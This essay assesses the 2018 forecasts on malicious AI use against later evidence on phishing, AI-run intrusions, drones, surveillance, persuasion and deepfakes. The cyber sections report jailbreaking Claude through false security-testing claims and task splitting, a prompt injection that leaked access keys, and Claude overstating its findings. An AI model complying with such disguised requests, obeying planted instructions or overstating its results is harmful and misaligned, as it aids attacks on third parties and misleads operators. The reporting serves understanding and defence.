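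In one scenario, Brundage and colleagues describe how the automated discovery of software flaws might spread. At first it makes large companies and some governments safer. After a year or two, criminals in eastern Europe use it for ransomware called WannaLaugh. Up-to-date computers mostly resist the program, but it infects hundreds of millions of older devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each.

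### The evidence in 2018

In 2016 Seymour and Tully, two researchers at the security company ZeroFox, tested a program that wrote phishing messages on Twitter. The program, described in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, first picked out users who seemed likely to fall for a message or would be valuable victims. It then found a topic that each user often wrote about, generated a short post with a link, and sent it when the user was usually active. The text came from a small neural network trained on phishing messages, Reddit posts and tweets. The links in the test only recorded who clicked.

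| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Bulk phishing, in earlier studies | 5–14% |
| Spear phishing by people, in an earlier study | 45% |
| The program, tested on 90 users | 30–66% |

The program seems to have done about as well as a person, but the comparison is rough because the other rates came from other researchers' studies of different people. The program also chose its targets, so part of its success may come from finding people who click on links rather than from writing well. A click also doesn't necessarily lead to a theft.

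People on Twitter were also used to broken English and shortened links, which helped the program. An earlier program that wrote emails had received two responses to 41 messages, although its targets were phishers, who may be unusually wary. Seymour and Tully concede in their slides that their program's grammar was bad and that users could defeat it by making their posts private.

The main evidence for automated hacking was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held in Las Vegas in August 2016 by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Seven machines had to find flaws in software they had never seen, repair their own copies and exploit the same flaws in their rivals' copies, without human help. Keeping the software running multiplied a machine's score, so a machine could not win by shutting everything down. Communications of the ACM reported that one machine found a version of a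 bug so difficult that researchers had published papers on why programs couldn't find it.

The winning machine, Mayhem, then played against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last. Brundage and colleagues wrote that it had "fared poorly", but expected rapid improvement. The final scores suggest the gap was already fairly small. LegitBS (2016), which organised the game, gave Mayhem 72,047 points, less than 2% below the next team but far below the winners' 113,555. Mayhem had also been ahead of human teams several times during the game.

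DARPA (2016) had expected it to come last, and wanted the technology for defence. The agency cited analysts' estimates that a typical flaw lasted ten months before somebody found and patched it. The machines in the contest had to find and patch flaws in seconds.

Researchers had also begun to automate ways to evade defences. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the 2018 report, had worked on a program that learned to alter malware so that antivirus software would miss it.

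None of this was the work of criminals. As evidence that criminals would follow, Brundage and colleagues cited a survey from the 2017 Black Hat security conference, in which 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. Cylance, which sold AI-based security products, reported in *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017) that it had questioned 100 attendees and that 62 of them saw a "high possibility" that hackers could use AI for attacks. This is weaker than a belief that hackers would do so, although Cylance's own summary used the stronger wording.

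Brundage and colleagues said they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They added that such attacks might be hard to recognise, because the recipient of a fraudulent email may not be able to tell whether a person or a program wrote it.

### Phishing with language models

The forecasts covered the five years to early 2023. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022, so for nearly all of that period few criminals can have had a cheap program that wrote convincing messages on any subject.

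*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) reports a better-controlled successor to the Twitter experiment. The researchers divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email. Of those who received a generic email, 12% clicked on its link, compared with 54% of those who received emails tailored by human experts. The click rate was also 54% for emails from an AI system that researched its targets and wrote to them on its own, and 56% when the system had some human help.

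Unlike Seymour and Tully, Heiding and colleagues tested all the methods in the same experiment. They showed that AI can write tailored messages that work far better than generic ones. But each group had about 25 people, so a single click changes a group's result by four percentage points, and the study can't show that AI and experts are equally good.

Criminals seem to have adopted the technique at about the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites industry reports that phishing rose sharply in 2024 and that attackers were using generative AI for it more often. It says AI very likely contributed to the rise. The forecast was therefore right, except that the change came about a year later than predicted. Nobody has measured how much of the money lost to phishing was lost because of AI.

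By 2026 at least one group had automated most of its phishing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russian-speaking spies whose AI agents chose and registered web addresses, set up the servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for victims. The spies mainly improved the agents' instructions.

### Intrusions run by AI agents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which hackers used its own model, Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. After the operators named a target, Claude mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. It broke in once a person had approved, and later sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

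In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At ten minutes for every four hours of AI work, one person could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once.

The group attacked about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude's reports often overstated its findings and sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the operators still had to check its results.

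Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Real security firms make similar requests, which is why the dual-use problem is so hard to solve with refusals.

A year later Anthropic was finding similar methods among criminals and lone activists. Its cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include these:

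| Attackers | What they did with AI | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Ran phishing, built malware and sorted stolen files | Copied more than 300,000 national identity records from one agency, and emails from at least eight organisations |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Searched for exposed passwords and access keys, then copied databases | Took more than a terabyte from one technology company, including millions of payment card records |
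| One French-speaking activist | Found and exploited flaws in political websites | Took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

The Russian-speaking group's agents also monitored whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Brundage and colleagues had forecast almost exactly this kind of adaptation in 2018, when they warned that attackers could use the results of antivirus programs as feedback for an AI.

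The evidence on automated extortion is more mixed. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to set ransom amounts and write the demands in attacks on at least 17 organisations. The ShinyHunters affiliates also threatened to publish the stolen data unless the victims paid, but Anthropic described them as using AI mainly for the theft. Stealing data from hundreds of companies takes far more work than demanding money for it, so criminals may have had more reason to automate the theft.

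All these accounts come from Anthropic and concern its own product, Claude. The company can see only what people do with Claude, and it chose its most notable cases. It has reasons to appear vigilant and perhaps to make its models seem powerful. But it also published details that embarrass it, including the false story that got past Claude's training.

The cases are a small part of the misuse Anthropic has found. It banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they coordinated AI agents rather than by their technical skill.

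This makes attribution harder in one respect, since investigators can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack comes from a government. However, the attackers had typed their plans into a company's system, where its staff could read them. Attackers can avoid leaving this evidence by running a downloadable model on their own computers. Two operators in another espionage group were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

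It is harder to say whether AI has increased the total harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, before most of these cases became public, found strong evidence that criminals and states were using AI in attacks. It left open whether this had made attacks more frequent or more severe, because better detection may also explain a rise in reported attacks. It also found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and had not created new ones. That supports the 2018 forecast of expanding threats more than the forecast of new ones.

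### General models instead of special tools

Brundage and colleagues expected reinforcement learning in particular to advance hacking. In this method a program learns by trial and error, as programs had learned to play Go. They mostly imagined specialised tools, such as one that searched for software flaws and another that disguised malware. They also mentioned chatbots and automatically generated text, but as aids to fraud and propaganda.

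General language models eventually did the hacking. They learn first by predicting text and can then write an email, read a manual or correct a program. Three of the report's 26 authors worked at OpenAI, which published its first GPT model four months later. The report contains little evidence that they expected such models to become capable of hacking.

This probably explains much of the delay. Seymour and Tully had to assemble their own collection of phishing messages to train their program because no standard one existed. A fraudster with a language model only has to describe the message. The difference is larger for an intrusion, which involves a long series of different tasks. A specialized tool handles one task and leaves the rest to a person, whereas a general model can attempt all of them.

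AI first carried out most of an intrusion in 2025, more than two years after the forecast period ended. But the emphasis on reinforcement learning was reasonable, because developers now use it to train language models in programming and other long tasks, which require the skills an intruder needs.

### Attacks on AI systems

Attackers have also targeted AI systems, as Brundage and colleagues expected, but often through prompt injection, a method they did not list. An attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Most AI systems in 2018 did not take instructions in ordinary language, so they did not have this weakness.

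In 2026, a financially motivated group used prompt injection against a company that sold AI services. Anthropic reported that the company's automated testing system followed the planted instructions and disclosed the access keys it held for several AI providers. The group then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. It was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed.

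Even criminals with no interest in AI research can sell stolen access keys or use them to run attacks at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. The activist who attacked political websites relied entirely on stolen keys for a month. Brundage and colleagues had worried that attackers would exploit AI systems on which defenders relied, but they did not discuss attackers stealing access to AI to attack someone else.

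The evidence on data poisoning still comes mainly from research. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says nobody has established whether outsiders could tamper with a major developer's model in this way. Successful tampering might go unnoticed for a long time, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

Adversarial examples have become part of ordinary hacking if the term includes malware altered to evade machine-learning detectors. The Russian-speaking group's agents may have been producing such examples every time they rebuilt a program. The better-known kind, such as an image of a stop sign with a few changed pixels, appears in many laboratory results but few known crimes.

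Model extraction has become a commercial dispute. The 2018 forecast imagined attackers recovering a model's internal settings. In distillation, a developer can instead copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training a new model on its answers. Anthropic now lists illicit distillation among the seven kinds of harm it investigates, alongside fraud and surveillance. The direct victim is usually the stronger model's developer, although the copy may also lack the original's safeguards.

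### Finding and repairing flaws

AI's ability to find software flaws has helped defenders at least as visibly as attackers. The software in DARPA's 2016 contest was custom-made for the event. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used real software, and AI found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in it, as well as some that nobody had planted, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

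In the autumn of 2026, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a website's server. PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling the problem "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and reports its claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did.

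But the defenders' lead was short, because word had leaked early. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. A private warning to a software maker protects people only while it stays private, and many feared that attackers with AI would work faster than the people installing patches. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

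Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, described massive worldwide patching. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The known damage by then was mostly disruption and the cost of repairs. As in the WannaLaugh scenario, defenders found flaws first, but the epidemic described in that scenario had not followed.

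Attackers search for flaws in the same way. The espionage group with the two undergraduates used AI agents to examine security products around the clock, and one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. In these cases, Anthropic found no hacking with its most capable models, whose use it restricts, so the attackers were using weaker ones. Whether attackers or defenders gain more still depends largely on how fast people install patches.

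Fixing flaws one at a time also leaves attackers free to look for the next. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, but such proofs used to be too laborious for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first to make the property true. One proof shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

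This is probably the largest of the benefits to defenders that Brundage and colleagues hoped for. They recommended research on such proofs when the work still took experts years. But a proof covers only the stated property, and it cannot stop an employee from giving a password to a fraudster. Most intrusions by the ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen or exposed credentials.

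## Physical security: drones and hijacked machines

Brundage and colleagues treated physical security separately, and expected attackers to gain an advantage over defenders in the near term, because a physical attack can happen anywhere and somebody has to pay for defences at each place. Google can improve its spam filter for all its email users at once, but nobody can protect everyone from drones carrying explosives with a single update.

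Suppose detecting and stopping drones costs \$500,000 a year at each site (an invented figure). An airport can afford that. Guarding 5,000 stations, markets and stadiums would cost \$2.5 billion a year, and an attacker could still choose somewhere else. Many people also live in countries that can't afford such defences even for their most important buildings.

### The forecasts

Robots were spreading quickly when the report appeared. Manufacturers supplied 254,000 industrial robots in 2015, about twice as many as in 2010, and sold about 5.4 million robots for personal and home use. Americans registered more than 670,000 drones with the aviation authorities in 2016 and 2017.

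Brundage and colleagues expected terrorists to use commercial drones and self-driving vehicles to deliver explosives or cause crashes. Automation would also give unskilled people abilities that used to take long training. Their example was a long-range rifle that aims itself. One person might launch many armed drones and do as much damage as a group. Swarms of robots could coordinate faster than people can, watch a large area and attack together. Attacks could also take place long after the attacker had left, and in places that no radio signal reaches. Attackers might also take over other people's cars and robots through the machines' software.

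*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) acknowledged that drones were dangerous even without AI, since the Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with piloted ones. A rise in drone attacks therefore wouldn't by itself confirm the report's forecasts. Some of the harm would also have to result from autonomy.

### The cleaning robot

The scenario about the murder of a finance minister is written as an investigator's report. Somebody in Potsdam pays cash for a cleaning robot of the same make that the ministry in Berlin uses. The robot enters the ministry's car park at night, follows two of the ministry's robots into a lift and parks beside them. It then cleans like the others until its camera detects the minister, at which point the robot drives up to her and explodes.

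| Step | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| Buying the robot | Nothing |
| Getting into the building | Navigation, and recognising the ministry's robots |
| Passing as a cleaner | Cleaning without anyone steering |
| Finding the minister | Recognising her |
| Setting off the bomb | Nothing |

In principle, a person with a camera and a remote control could do everything AI does here. AI replaces that person, who would otherwise have to steer a cleaning robot for hours. It contributes less to the attacker's anonymity, because investigators can't trace the robot past its cash sale, and shops around Berlin sell several hundred of these robots every week.

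The cleaning was probably the hardest step in 2018. Face recognition was already routine, but a single machine that could collect litter, sweep corridors and look after windows would have been a remarkable product. So the murder depends mostly on progress that nearly everyone would welcome. It also depends on people not questioning a strange robot. Brundage and colleagues thought people might trust robots too much, and cited work by Booth and colleagues on whether students would let one into a secure dormitory.

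### Hijacked cars and robots

The main real example of a hijacked machine in these catalogues was a Jeep. Hackers first brought it to a standstill on a busy highway, and later found ways to make it accelerate and control its steering. Although the Jeep was not self-driving, it was vulnerable because software controlled its engine and steering, and the hackers could access that software.

Self-driving cars can also be fooled by adversarial examples such as altered stop signs. If many cars run the same AI, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose an altered sign has a 1% chance of fooling any particular design (again an invented figure). If 10,000 passing cars all had different designs, about 100 would misread it. If they all had the same design, there would be a 99% chance that none would misread it and a 1% chance that all 10,000 would. The average is the same, but the worst case is a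 hundred times as bad, and an attacker would look for a sign that works. However, the maker could correct all 10,000 identical cars with one update. Brundage and colleagues thought the worst case of this kind might be an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which could make them attack civilians or their own side.

Armed groups have exploited their enemies' machines in simpler ways. According to *On the Horizon*, a history of drone terrorism up to early 2025, Hezbollah had reportedly intercepted unsecured video from Israeli drones by 1997. Without needing to control the drones, it used the footage to ambush a commando unit and killed 12 soldiers.

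### Drone attacks by armed groups and gangs

The Islamic State was the first terrorist group to use armed drones on a large scale, between about 2014 and 2018. It bought commercial models and used them to scout, film propaganda, guide suicide car bombs and drop grenades. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, note that this took very little technical expertise.

That partly confirms the forecast about unskilled attackers, and automation is part of the reason. Small drones were unstable and hard to fly a decade before the 2018 report, but newer ones kept themselves steady. The same improvement helped any hobbyist, and it owed little to machine learning, the report's main subject.

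Many other groups have since used drones. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small explosive drones to attack the cameras, observation towers and communications along the Gaza border, leaving Israeli forces partly blind when its fighters broke through. Non-state groups have used drones in at least nine African countries, according to Lawfare, at first mainly for surveillance and then increasingly for attack. An analysis reported by ADF Magazine found that 41% of insurgents' drone uses in the Sahel and northern Nigeria were weaponised attacks, about 22% were intelligence-gathering, and the rest combined the two. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that armed drones played a key role in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces by the Islamic State's West African branch in October 2025.

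Criminals also use drones as weapons. Researchers attributed 221 incidents with weaponised drones in Mexico between 2021 and 2025 to cartels or other criminal groups. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that 27 of these attacks killed a total of 77 people. The rest killed nobody, but may have injured people or driven them from their homes. The Miami Herald describes a surge in drone attacks across Latin America that also involves guerrillas.

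### Human pilots

Most of this harm still seems to come from drones piloted by people. *On the Horizon* concludes that, apart from the Houthis in Yemen, terrorists were still using drones much as the Islamic State had in 2015–2017. Even in Ukraine, people piloted the vast majority of drones remotely and coordinated them by hand. News reports often call any large group of drones a swarm, but the machines in a true swarm coordinate themselves, and the history found no swarms of that kind in the war.

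Armies have since gone further. Ukrainian drones, for example, divide targets among themselves. Gangs and insurgents appear to lag behind armies. A February 2026 article in Small Wars Journal still said that AI-enabled autonomy would strengthen the cartels in the future.

The Houthis' drone attacks come closest to the forecast of attacks carried out far from the attacker. American intelligence estimated in 2024 that one of their drones could fly 2,500 km. But such drones mainly fly to a preset destination, which requires an autopilot and satellite navigation but no ability to choose a target. Iran also made much of this range possible by supplying designs, technical help and training.

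Autonomy may have spread slowly partly because armed groups have plenty of people. The Islamic State and Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew the Syrian government in 2024, each assigned their drones to a dedicated brigade. Ukrainian intelligence reportedly sent the Syrian group about 20 experienced operators along with 150 drones. A group that can recruit or borrow pilots has less use for software that replaces them. The forecast that one person could direct many machines matters more for a lone attacker.

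Jamming gives armed groups the same reason armies have to want autonomous drones, but fibre-optic tethers are a simpler remedy. According to War on the Rocks, the combatants in Myanmar's civil war have begun to use tethered drones. The control signal travels through the cable, so a person can keep steering when radio signals are jammed. As long as this works well enough, even a heavily jammed group can manage without AI.

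### Attackers who consulted chatbots

A violent person can also use AI without a robot. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend, and a court later convicted him of treason. The chatbot may have affected his resolve, but it didn't give him a skilled attacker's abilities, and using a crossbow requires little skill.

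In January 2025, an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained only public information and came with warnings. This case is closer to what the 2018 report predicted, though a trained soldier is a poor example of an unskilled attacker, and he might have found the same information with a search engine.

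*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) found little evidence that generative AI had made terrorists much more capable. The technology helped them produce propaganda and research targets faster, but it could also mislead them with invented answers. The paper argued that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. The New Orleans attack on New Year's Day 2025, in which the attacker killed 14 people with a truck, fits this view.

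Some later evidence is more worrying. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University published interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. The interviews don't show how many more people the group killed as a result. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make planning and recruitment gradually easier rather than transform terrorism overnight.

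### Makers, sellers and explosives

The 2018 report proposed several controls. One company, DJI, had about 70% of the world market for consumer drones, so Brundage and colleagues thought governments could regulate drones more easily than AI software. Governments might require manufacturers to protect drones against hacking and tampering. Shops could restrict sales of potentially lethal models, as they do with guns. Owners could register their drones, and built-in software could keep drones away from airports. The police could also control explosives, which an attacker would need as well as a drone.

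The no-fly software has a mixed record. In 2017 DJI blocked its drones from flying in parts of Iraq and Syria, but the Islamic State continued its drone attacks that year. In January 2025 the company stopped enforcing most of its no-fly zones in the United States and began showing pilots a warning instead.

Controls on makers and sellers work less well once people can build drones themselves. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) attribute the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, freely available knowledge and improvised production. The Islamic State bought drones through legitimate businesses that served as fronts, and the Syrian rebels printed parts in their own workshops. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen that the market might become less concentrated, but they said less about people who would bypass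 it.

Controlling explosives is probably the most useful of these measures where the police are effective. In 2011 Rezwan Ferdaus planned to attack government buildings in Washington with remote-controlled aircraft. He easily got an aircraft, but undercover FBI agents supplied his explosives. This control fails where an armed group already has grenades and mortar shells, which may be why so many drone attacks happen in war zones and cartel territory. Governments there also need physical defences. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) recommends several layers of them, which again raises the problem of cost.

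### The missing weapons

The 2018 report hardly mentions biological and chemical weapons. It refers to the monitoring of chemical plants as a possible model for monitoring computing hardware, and to the dispute over gain-of-function research as a model for debates about publication. None of its scenarios involves someone using AI to make a poison or a pathogen. Yet by 2025 this had become one of the main worries about misuse. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons.

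The report's stated scope doesn't exclude these weapons. Terrorists had considered using drones for chemical or biological attacks since the 1990s.

The five-year horizon probably explains part of the omission. In early 2018 no chatbot could usefully answer a question about laboratory work, and the general public didn't have one that could until the end of the forecast period. But the horizon can't explain all of the omission, because drug-discovery software had proposed thousands of toxic molecules in an experiment by 2021, well within the five years.

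The choice of experts may matter as much. Only one of the 36 participants in the Oxford workshop, Guy Collyer, was listed under an organisation devoted to biological risk, and he did not become an author.

They may also have thought that lack of information was not the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a lot of money, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, far fewer than the cult had hoped. Glazzard and colleagues still argued in 2026 that making and using such weapons takes great skill, even if a chatbot can explain how.

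The authors may instead have left the subject out on purpose, to avoid giving anyone ideas. Several of them worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom and probably knew his work on information hazards. But they published scenarios about assassination and mass extortion, so a gap in expertise and a short time horizon seem more likely explanations.

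## Political security: surveillance, propaganda and fabricated media

Brundage and colleagues used "political security" to mean a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully, freely and productively, and to carry out broadly just policies by legitimate means. An attack can undermine this ability without disabling any computers or hurting anyone.

Earlier lists of AI dangers included little about surveillance and propaganda. Pistono and Yampolskiy imagined total surveillance and the takeover of governments, but by a superintelligence. In 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark raised many legal questions, one of which was how software that interprets camera footage and emails fits with the right to privacy. The 2018 report described how people could use ordinary software for surveillance and propaganda, and gave these uses the same rank as hacking and armed drones.

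Governments mostly defend against hackers and drones, but in political security a government may be the one attacking, with its own citizens as the target. Those citizens can't turn to the police for protection, because the police run the surveillance system. Brundage and colleagues thought it would be even harder to stop authoritarian governments from making full use of AI than to protect debate in democracies, and the countermeasures they listed were mainly for democracies.

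Like the report's definition of malicious use, this definition leaves room for political disagreement. In 2017 the chairman of Google's parent company announced that Google would rank two Russian state outlets lower in its search results. People could disagree about whether that change defended truthful discussion or manipulated it.

### The cost of watching people

In 2018, many governments could already collect data on most of their citizens, but using it was expensive. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people in a country of 16 million. AI could lower the cost by choosing whom to watch, for example by analysing who talks to whom and picking out the likely leaders of an opposition group. It could also do much of the watching, by finding the few seconds of video that matter and passing them to an officer. If software discards 99% of the footage, the same officers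 can cover a hundred times as many cameras.

In one of the report's scenarios, a man called Avinash writes angry posts about corruption and orders some smoke bombs and materials for a protest sign. The next day a police officer comes for him at work, because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. When he objects, the officer tells him that he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy.

In fact he could. Suppose that 100 people in a country of 10 million adults are planning serious violence, and that the system is right about 99.9% of the violent people and 99.9% of the others. It flags nearly all of the 100, but also 0.1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. The share of flagged people who are dangerous is then

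$$\frac{100}{100+10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

A government that only wanted to prevent violence would consider this a serious fault, but one that wanted to discourage protest might not mind, because a police visit also discourages harmless people from speaking out.

When the report appeared, police in the Xinjiang region of China were already doing something similar. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones and picked out people for officers to investigate. According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for internment camps.

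The software seems to have been fairly crude. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' app and found rules as simple as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to somebody else. Xinjiang therefore supports the claim that cheap analysis helps a repressive government, but it is weaker evidence that the government needs machine learning. Moscow is better evidence for the second claim. In 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition cameras had helped the police arrest hundreds of protesters.

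Language models can reduce the cost further because they can read what people write. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned users who were working on a social media monitoring tool, which they said sent reports about protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. Democracies can buy similar technology. Mass surveillance of Americans was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the US military in 2026.

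### Persuasion

Brundage and colleagues expected people to use AI to find those most open to a message and reach them when it would have the most effect. Researchers could already predict personality fairly well from public profiles, and perhaps depression too. A campaign might send a personalized message to each voter in a swing district, or a terrorist group might look for likely recruits. The reasoning is the same as for tailored fraud, but the goal is a vote or a recruit instead of money.

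Their evidence included a study, published in 2014 and unrelated to elections, in which Facebook altered the newsfeeds of more than half a million users to see whether the mood of what people read affected the mood of what they wrote. It did, but the effect was modest.

The influence of any such method is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by how much it changes each of them. Facebook's experiment reached an enormous number of people but had a very small effect on each of them, while recent experiments with chatbots have found much larger effects on far fewer people.

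In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their agreement with statements about British politics before and after a conversation with a language model. The model had instructions to argue for one side. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale than a fixed message from the same model, which made it 41% more persuasive. These two figures imply that the message moved people about 7 points and the conversation about 10:

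$$\frac{2.94}{0.41} \approx 7.2, \qquad 7.2 + 2.94 \approx 10.1.$$

With the newer GPT-4.5, the advantage of conversation was 3.60 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained, or perhaps 4 points.

The experiments give less support to the forecast about tailoring. Adapting the arguments to each person increased persuasion less than training or instructing the model to be persuasive. Giving people a lot of information was the most effective approach. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

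Many of the participants may have moved only from mild opposition to indifference, so a ten-point change on an agreement scale doesn't mean that one person in ten would vote differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which people could sign real petitions on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had talked to one about something neutral.

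The effects on opinions and on signing were uncorrelated. People who said they had learned more from the conversation changed their opinions more, but they weren't more likely to sign. Predicting people's actions from experiments that only measured their opinions is therefore risky.

Reach is the main limitation. The researchers paid the participants to take part, and acknowledged that it may be hard to get people to engage like this otherwise. Suppose that 2% of voters had such a conversation, and that it changed votes as often as it produced signatures, which is generous because signing a petition takes little commitment. The result would move by

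$$0.02 \times 12.8 \approx 0.26 \text{ percentage points}.$$

That would rarely matter, although George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

Campaigns may use AI to reach more people. A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would eventually phone voters to persuade them (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Many people already consult chatbots, so a company or government that quietly slanted a popular one wouldn't have to find an audience.

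### Bots, forgeries and noise

A "bot" here is an automated social media account made to look like a person's. Brundage and colleagues noted that bots appeared to have been used in attempts to sway opinion during the 2016 US election and the Syrian civil war. Many of these bots were barely automated, and one person might manage a large number of them. AI could write separate posts and hold separate conversations for each account.

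The report is inconsistent about how well the bots of the time worked. Brundage and colleagues write in one passage that bots have been shown to be able to influence political beliefs, and in another that it is unclear how far they succeed in shaping opinion. The second judgement is safer, because the evidence that bots helped to spread false news was better than the evidence that they got people to believe it.

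Bots can hide the truth without convincing anyone, by publishing so much false or distracting material that people struggle to find what is true. The report calls this a denial-of-information attack. Good evidence of deliberate attacks is scarce, but such material is now plentiful. In November 2026 the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn asked whether AI was running several local news websites, after stories appeared under the names of at least three journalists who had not written them. Whoever published those stories may only have wanted advertising money.

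The first deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's, became widely known in late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were still writing. Most were pornographic, and people shared them on Reddit in forums that clearly labelled them as fake. Reddit and other sites then began removing them, which probably slowed their spread somewhat. Brundage and colleagues thought recording and authentication were still ahead of forgery, but they expected realistic videos of political leaders saying things they never said.

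Such videos appeared within the five years. In March 2022 a forged video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. It was unconvincing, and people quickly recognised it as a fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) also mentions a deepfake that discouraged opponents from voting in an Indian election and a false report of a bombing at the Pentagon. The forecast was right about what people would make, but these cases don't show that forgeries changed the course of a war or an election.

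### The 2026 midterms

AI had no outsized role in misinformation during the 2024 US elections, according to PolitiFact, and campaigns were wary of it. By 2026 they were using it openly. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced political ads by May 2026 and 164 by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending by 11 October. The same researchers had found less than $50,000 in such spending in 2024.

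After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads, citing a final figure from fact-checkers at Poynter.

These sums mainly cover the cost of showing the ads, which may have been cheap to make. AI has done little to reduce the price of airtime, just as it did little to reduce what a fraudster pays to move stolen money. The count also includes ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a picture of a handshake, and few people would call those ads an attack on anyone's security.

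In September, 69% of the ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, carried no notice that AI had been involved, and no federal rule required one. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers found some of the AI ads by searching for those notices and so were more likely to miss ads without one.

The Texas Senate race had some of the most aggressive examples of fabricated political media. Republican candidate Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue about God and gender. Texas bans political deepfakes, but only in the 30 days before an election. Some other attacks on Talarico hardly needed AI. He had said the southern border should have a giant welcome mat and a lock on the door, and his critics often omitted the part about the lock.

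Talarico won in an election where Republicans lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, described him as one of the most deepfaked candidates. This is evidence that the ads couldn't prevent a party's losses in a bad year, but it doesn't show that they had no effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the ads.

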